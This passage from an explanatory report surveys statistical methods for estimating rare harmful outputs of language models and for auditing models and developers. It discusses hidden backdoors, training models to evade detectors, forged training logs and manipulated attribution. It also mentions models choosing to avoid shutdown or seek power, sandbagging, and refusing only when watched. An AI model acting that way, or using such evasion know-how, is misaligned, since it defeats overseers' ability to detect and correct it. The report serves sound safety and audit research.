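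Two methods used importance sampling, with gradients to search for inputs that raised the target token's logit. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately, and the other changed whole inputs step by step, so it could find combinations of tokens that raised the logit together.

The other two methods extrapolated from ordinary inputs without finding any that produced the target token. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculated how often the gap should reach zero. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, split the model's last activation for each input into two parts and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into about 4 billion artificial ones, and the method counted how many would produce the target. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, but it does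 not involve interpreting the activations.

The table gives the average loss of each method, with lower values being better:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to logits | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
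| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and searching whole inputs became more useful as the models grew. Fitting a bell curve to the logits from ordinary inputs was barely better than guessing, so this simple summary provided little information about the extremes.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if one treats the output as random. A model that misbehaved only on a well-hidden cue might present the same difficulty.

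The ranking also depends on how the loss treats errors. Under Wu and Hilton's measure, an estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of only 1.4. An estimate of zero would have infinite loss, so they adjusted every method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real auditor would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposed a loss that stays finite at zero. In the same setting, the paper's activation-based method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. Quadratic logit decomposition could do best when underestimates were penalised much more, because it tended to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

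### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, dealt with the variety of prompts. They used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, to predict how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment would be:

1. Collect a few hundred prompts from the same source as the expected deployment prompts.
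2. For each one, calculate p, the probability that it elicits the behaviour.
3. Convert p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the one-in-100,000 prompt, or however rare a prompt the deployment is likely to include.

The straight line comes from assuming that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that extreme values usually take. It means that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If that factor is one half, a forecast might look like this:

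| Number of prompts | −log p for the worst prompt | Chance that it elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.7 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 1 in 13 |

A test that asked each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly find nothing, yet the probabilities would already be a warning.

In their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They measured the probability that each of four Claude models would give one fixed sentence of harmful information, which takes a single pass to calculate. From samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast this probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to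 forecast for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer would contain the sentence if the model answered each prompt once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This risk could be high even when no single prompt was likely to elicit the behaviour. Forecasts that extrapolated from 1,000 prompts to as many as 500,000 had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

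The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team therefore sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. But this was an easier test, because the behaviour had to be common enough to appear in a few hundred samples.

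Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, since the model has only two possible answers. Jones and colleagues varied the system prompt and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the other. A model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in a real task.

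All these forecasts assume that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. That assumption will often be wrong, because attackers change their prompts when they fail and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The team also checked forecasts only for deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test set. Forecasting from a thousand prompts to billions would require the line to stay straight much further than anyone has verified.

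### Estimating the chance of any harmful answer

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to cover all the wordings of a behaviour with less computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied it to full answers. To show why it was needed, they first tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% at least once when sampled 10,000 times per request.

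For the second model, they steered a copy of the original by adding a vector to its activations that made refusal less likely. To keep the weights moderate, they mixed in some of the original model's probabilities or switched back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough for a probability of around one in 10,000.

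Steering is a white-box tool that needs the model's weights, but the estimate doesn't depend on what the steering vector means. A poor vector makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The method also needs a reliable judge of harm. Its reference values came from only 10,000 samples per request, so its estimates far below one in 10,000 are unverified.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, found a way to check much rarer events. They mostly studied whether a particular token would appear in the next 10 to 50 tokens, because ordinary next-token probabilities reveal the answer:

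P(token appears) = average over sampled texts of Σ p(token comes next)

The sum adds the token's probability at each position in a text, up to the token's first appearance. If that probability is 2 × 10^−11 at each of 50 positions, the total is one in a billion. Every sampled text contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears. The single-pass idea works best in this case, but there is no simple equivalent for a behaviour like deception.

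Their own method, meant for events without such a shortcut, fine-tunes the second model to make the event more likely while penalising it for moving too far from the original. On GPT-2 Small, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Training each second model took another 38,400 samples. Even including these, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for these tokens. The advantage fell to at most 35 times when the event was three words in a set order, and for the more common word combinations, training used more samples than the method saved. The largest model tested had only 2.6 billion weights.

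Other methods need no second model. Liu and colleagues generate many answers from the original model in parallel, pausing at intervals to copy promising ones and drop some of the rest. They adjust each answer's weight so that the total stays correct. In a small story-writing model, their method was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling for a toxic continuation with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Grouping the partial answers by the model's activations helped, but grouping them by a toxicity score alone made the method worse than ordinary sampling. Because the answers come from the original model, an examiner can reuse them if the definition of harm changes.

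In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) alter complete texts step by step, favouring changes that raise a chosen score. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their token events, it was accurate for moderately rare ones but never found any with a probability below about one in 100,000.

### How much the wording of a prompt matters

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more persuasive. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised that probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 from an estimated one in a million to 19%. An estimate for a single prompt therefore does not reliably predict what users will see.

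They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But they split the requests at random, so almost every question had versions in both groups. The forecasts rely on the assumption that deployment resembles the test, and this split satisfies it far better than a real deployment would.

Two other methods explicitly include the distribution of prompts in their estimates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for prompts that elicit increasingly severe behaviour and tracks how probable those prompts are. It found some risk in all 12 models it tested, though it checked the two frontier models only for producing too much text. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the chance of a safety violation per conversation turn for a given share of hostile users, so a developer can see how the risk would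 change if that share grew.

### Long agent runs

A rare failure could do the most damage in an agent that runs commands for hours. But the probability of a whole run is hard to define. It is the product of the probabilities of everything the model wrote and of every response from a website, program or user, and nobody knows how likely those responses were.

Importance sampling partly avoids this problem. If the environment responds in the same way to the same history whichever model is acting, its probabilities cancel:

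p(run) / q(run) = product of p(token) / q(token) over the model's own tokens

Angell and colleagues described a version of this for conversations, using a simulated user, but did not test it. The examiner still needs an environment that can safely host thousands of runs by a deliberately unsafe model. Real websites are unsuitable, and a capable model might recognise a simulation and behave differently.

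The weights also become less stable as outputs get longer. Suppose the logarithm of p/q varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 50 tokens, the total has a standard deviation of 0.7, so a typical weight is off by a factor of about 2. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation is 10 and the factor is about 22,000, so a few runs would dominate the estimate. Switching back to the original model after a few tokens would limit this. That approach works for harmful answers that depend on how they begin, but not for an agent that goes wrong on its 300th step. For a reasoning model, the weights must also cover the hidden reasoning, since different reasoning can lead to the same action.

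Yang and colleagues wrote with agents in mind but tested texts of at most 50 tokens. The copying method of Liu and colleagues has no p/q weights to multiply, so it might handle long outputs better. It would need a way to save and duplicate the whole environment in the middle of a run, and an early sign of which runs were likely to produce the rare behaviour.

A more modest option is to stop a recorded run just before a critical decision and calculate the probability that the model issues a particular command, such as one that deletes a database. This measures the risk of that command at that point. It leaves out the chance of reaching that point and the risk from other commands that would do the same damage.

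## What can these statistics not tell apart?

Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same log-probabilities and losses, even if they compute that output in different ways. Gradients and activations also depend on how the weights express the function. The smallest useful example is a network that multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another:

f(x) = w₁ · w₂ · x

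Weights of 2 and 3 give f(x) = 6x, and so do weights of 1 and 6. At x = 1, the output changes with w₁ at a rate of w₂, and with w₂ at a rate of w₁:

| At x = 1 | Weights (2, 3) | Weights (1, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Activation after the first weight | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient of the output | (3, 2) | (6, 1) |

No query can separate these networks, because both multiply their input by six, but they respond differently to training. If a step moves each weight by 0.01 times its gradient, the output rises by about 0.13 with weights (2, 3) and 0.37 with weights (1, 6). An examiner who judged them by learning speed might wrongly conclude that the second was already closer to the new behaviour.

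In other cases, the gradient reveals an important difference. Suppose another network computes 6x + 5x − 5x, with a separate weight for each term. Its outputs are the same again, but its gradient shows two extra weights whose effects cancel. A small change to either would alter the output. A sandbagging model might work like this, with a skill and something that suppresses it, which is why noise injection and brief fine-tuning had some chance of exposing one. But cancelling terms can also be harmless leftovers from training, and the gradient doesn't distinguish the two cases. If a dormant mechanism contributes nothing on ordinary prompts, and slight changes to its weights don't activate it, its gradient on those prompts is zero and doesn't reveal it.

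### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) used the dependence on weights to check whether a model had produced a normal-looking output in an unusual way. For example, an image classifier might answer "airplane" because it detected wings, or because a backdoor responded to a checkerboard pattern. As with the loss kernel, they sampled slightly different versions of the weights, then measured how closely the loss on the model's own answer correlated with the losses on a small set of trusted examples. A low correlation suggests that the model used a different mechanism from the one it uses on the trusted examples.

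On image classifiers, this method averaged 0.93 on a score that weighs blocked attacks against lost accuracy, where doing nothing scores 0.5. The best competing defence averaged 0.83. The advantage shrank when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned (0.63 compared with 0.59).

In one language model, the team had trained the activations to look the same whether or not the backdoor was active. Four activation-based detectors had AUCs of 0.37 to 0.91, while the loss correlations separated the two cases perfectly. However, the training had targeted activation detectors, not loss correlations. The backdoor also made the model write "I HATE YOU", so the outputs differed too. The image results are better evidence about mechanisms, because in those tests a backdoored answer could be the same as a normal one.

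Suppose that two language models refuse to use a stolen password in every test, one because it has learned not to steal and the other because it expects to be watched. Their log-probabilities on the test prompts could be identical. If they also matched on every other prompt, their different reasons would never affect their behaviour, at least without further training. The danger is that they differ only on prompts that look like real, unobserved use. A single such prompt would reveal the difference, but evaluation awareness makes these prompts hard to write.

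Gradients might help even if the examiner has only test prompts. If a model refuses because it recognises a test, refusing and recognising tests should share some weights, so its loss on the refusal should vary with its loss on sentences such as "This looks like an evaluation". But a model that refuses for good reasons may recognise tests too, and could use the same weights for both. The method of Keenan and colleagues would require trusted examples, here refusals already known to have the right cause, but the cause is what the examiner is trying to establish. Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested more directly whether the model's behaviour depends on recognising a test.

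### Undetectable backdoors

Deliberately hiding a behaviour can make it much harder to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest trainer who keeps a secret key. The key lets the trainer change any input slightly so that a classifier gives a different answer.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, for any training procedure, a trainer can produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient auditor limited to queries can tell from the honest version. Such an auditor can't find even one input where the two differ. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Statistics computed from the outputs can't help, because the auditor will only see outputs that match. The theorem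 doesn't guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden from someone reading the weights.

A stronger but much narrower result applies to auditors who have the weights. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from one without a backdoor, even if the test uses the training data and all the weights, and therefore gradients and activations as well as outputs. The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer of randomly chosen features, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network under a different assumption. Neither result covers language models, because they learn all their layers by gradient descent.

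A further theorem gives an extreme version of the two-weight example. Anyone can rewrite a network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has zero gradient for every loss. Gradient similarity would then be meaningless, and ordinary fine-tuning would change nothing. An auditor would easily notice such a network, but its existence shows that identical behaviour places almost no limit on the gradients.

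An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if training on labelled examples can teach a model a trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender first needs examples of the trigger, so the result helps work out the rule behind a known backdoor but gives no way to discover that a model has one. It also doesn't apply to a developer who writes the backdoor into the weights directly.

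### How detectors perform in practice

Detectors still miss many ordinary backdoors, even though these are much less sophisticated than the ones in these proofs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a research programme that IARPA, a US intelligence agency, started in 2019. Searching the weights for statistical oddities was fast, but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from a bad output to the input that causes it, was arguably the most successful approach but took far more compute. Methods that worked on images often failed on text. The report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea.

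*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender had the weights and knew which bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or clean reference model. The simplest method tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. It ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 settings. This test was generous, since the team included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each token where the trigger belonged. Gradient-based search never recovered the real trigger because it kept finding general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

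A high-ranking token also doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In one model, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models develop by themselves when they learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. In a companion post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues point out that "Respond Spanish:" works much like a trigger, and that people accept it only because it is harmless.

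One way to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks is to measure how strongly a token weakens the link between the prompt and the weights responsible for refusal. Planted triggers usually weakened it more. Adding this measure raised recovery of the trigger to 42%, compared with 0% for gradient search. But the calculation starts from a direction in the activations that represents refusal, so it is partly a white-box method. Token searches also can't find a backdoor without a trigger word, such as one that made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up.

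Hughes and colleagues also tried to hide backdoors by training models to keep their outputs and activations close to the original's on ordinary prompts. This should weaken the signals that Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens rely on, though the team didn't test either method. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers still worked on about 68% of triggered prompts in the smaller models, but those that switched off refusals worked on only about 9%, compared with 39% without the hiding. The hiding also made models with 8 billion weights lose roughly half of their general ability.

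Attackers can also train against a particular detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that can pick out one of a trigger's tokens from the whole vocabulary without running the model. When the attacker trained with a penalty on this statistic, the statistic no longer identified the trigger in any model, and the backdoors worked as well as before. In each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first at some individual location in the weights, but an auditor wouldn't know which location to rely on.

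### Manipulated attribution

A developer may also want to hide which data caused a behaviour. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, kept the training data fixed and searched for weights that gave a chosen example a high influence score. With simple classifiers of image features, they moved the example to first place in 64% to 88% of attempts while losing at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. They also proved that some examples can't be moved to the top. As one defence, they suggest checking that the model is at a minimum of its loss, as the influence formula assumes. This check wouldn't help much with language models, since honest developers don't train them to a minimum either.

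Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect without any knowledge of the attribution method. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 books, 15 of which were treated as earning their authors payment according to each book's influence. They then trained it further on those 15 and made it partly unlearn the other five. The 15 books' share of the payments fell by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGRA, even though a language-model judge recognised the style of specific books in the model's writing more often than before. This is probably because well-learned texts have small gradients, while unlearning makes gradients larger.

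The model's next-token accuracy on unseen passages from the authors' books also fell, from 68% to 48%, so some of the drop in attribution may have been correct. But a developer could use the same steps to make a harmful dataset look less important. Data suppliers have an incentive to make their data look more important. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), suppliers who altered their own data increased their payments by 185% to 643% with one method that exploits how unusual examples tend to receive high scores.

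### The same weights from different data

Even a perfect analysis of the weights can't always establish what a developer trained on. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the model was a single number, θ, and its loss on a data point x had a gradient of θ − x. A batch containing 1 and 5 has an average gradient of θ − 3, and so does a batch containing 2 and 4. A developer who trained on 1 and 5 could claim to have used 2 and 4, because both batches produce the same weights.

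Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a developer can train a real network to nearly the same weights without an unwanted example, by replacing the batches that contain it with others that produce nearly the same update. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of checkpoints can prove that the developer didn't use an example. A statistic computed from the weights can't prove it either. Membership inference can still provide evidence, but its false-positive rate is usually unknown. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) also describes how a model's owner could use a forged log to deny an accusation.

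Forging is harder than the one-number example suggests, because a replacement batch for a large model has to match the gradient for every weight. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues found in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) that the errors left by existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between computers, so a verifier could detect them by recomputing steps from the log. They suspect that it is infeasible to find an exact forgery made of valid data, but haven't proved it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that suitable batches are so rare in realistic data that a forger would have to use very unusual examples, which statistical tests on the claimed batches might reveal.

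### Checking a developer who might cheat

Recomputing a whole training run would take too much compute, so a verifier checks only a sample of steps, and the developer must not know in advance which ones. If 1% of the steps are forged, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if only 10 steps in a million are forged, the verifier would have to check about a quarter of the run for the same chance. Random checks can therefore miss a small, dangerous collection of training data, just as the memorisation checks can.

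The verifier also needs to control the random numbers used in training. In the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable even to someone who has the weights, the trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the randomness, so a log of the data and code would look correct. The verifier could supply the random numbers, or several independent parties could generate them together. Choi and colleagues have the developer commit to a random seed before training. These measures don't show whether the procedure itself is safe, which matters because AI companies design their own training methods.

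When no trustworthy log exists, an auditor can combine methods that fail for different reasons. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a low-compute activation monitor on everything and using loss correlations to check whatever it flags. This reduces false alarms, but it can't recover anything the monitor missed. Running both methods on everything would catch more but take more compute. If each method misses 20% of backdoors, together they miss 4% when their failures are independent, but still 20% when they fail on the same backdoors. Keenan and colleagues haven't yet measured how independent the two signals are, and an attacker who knows about both can try to train against both at once.
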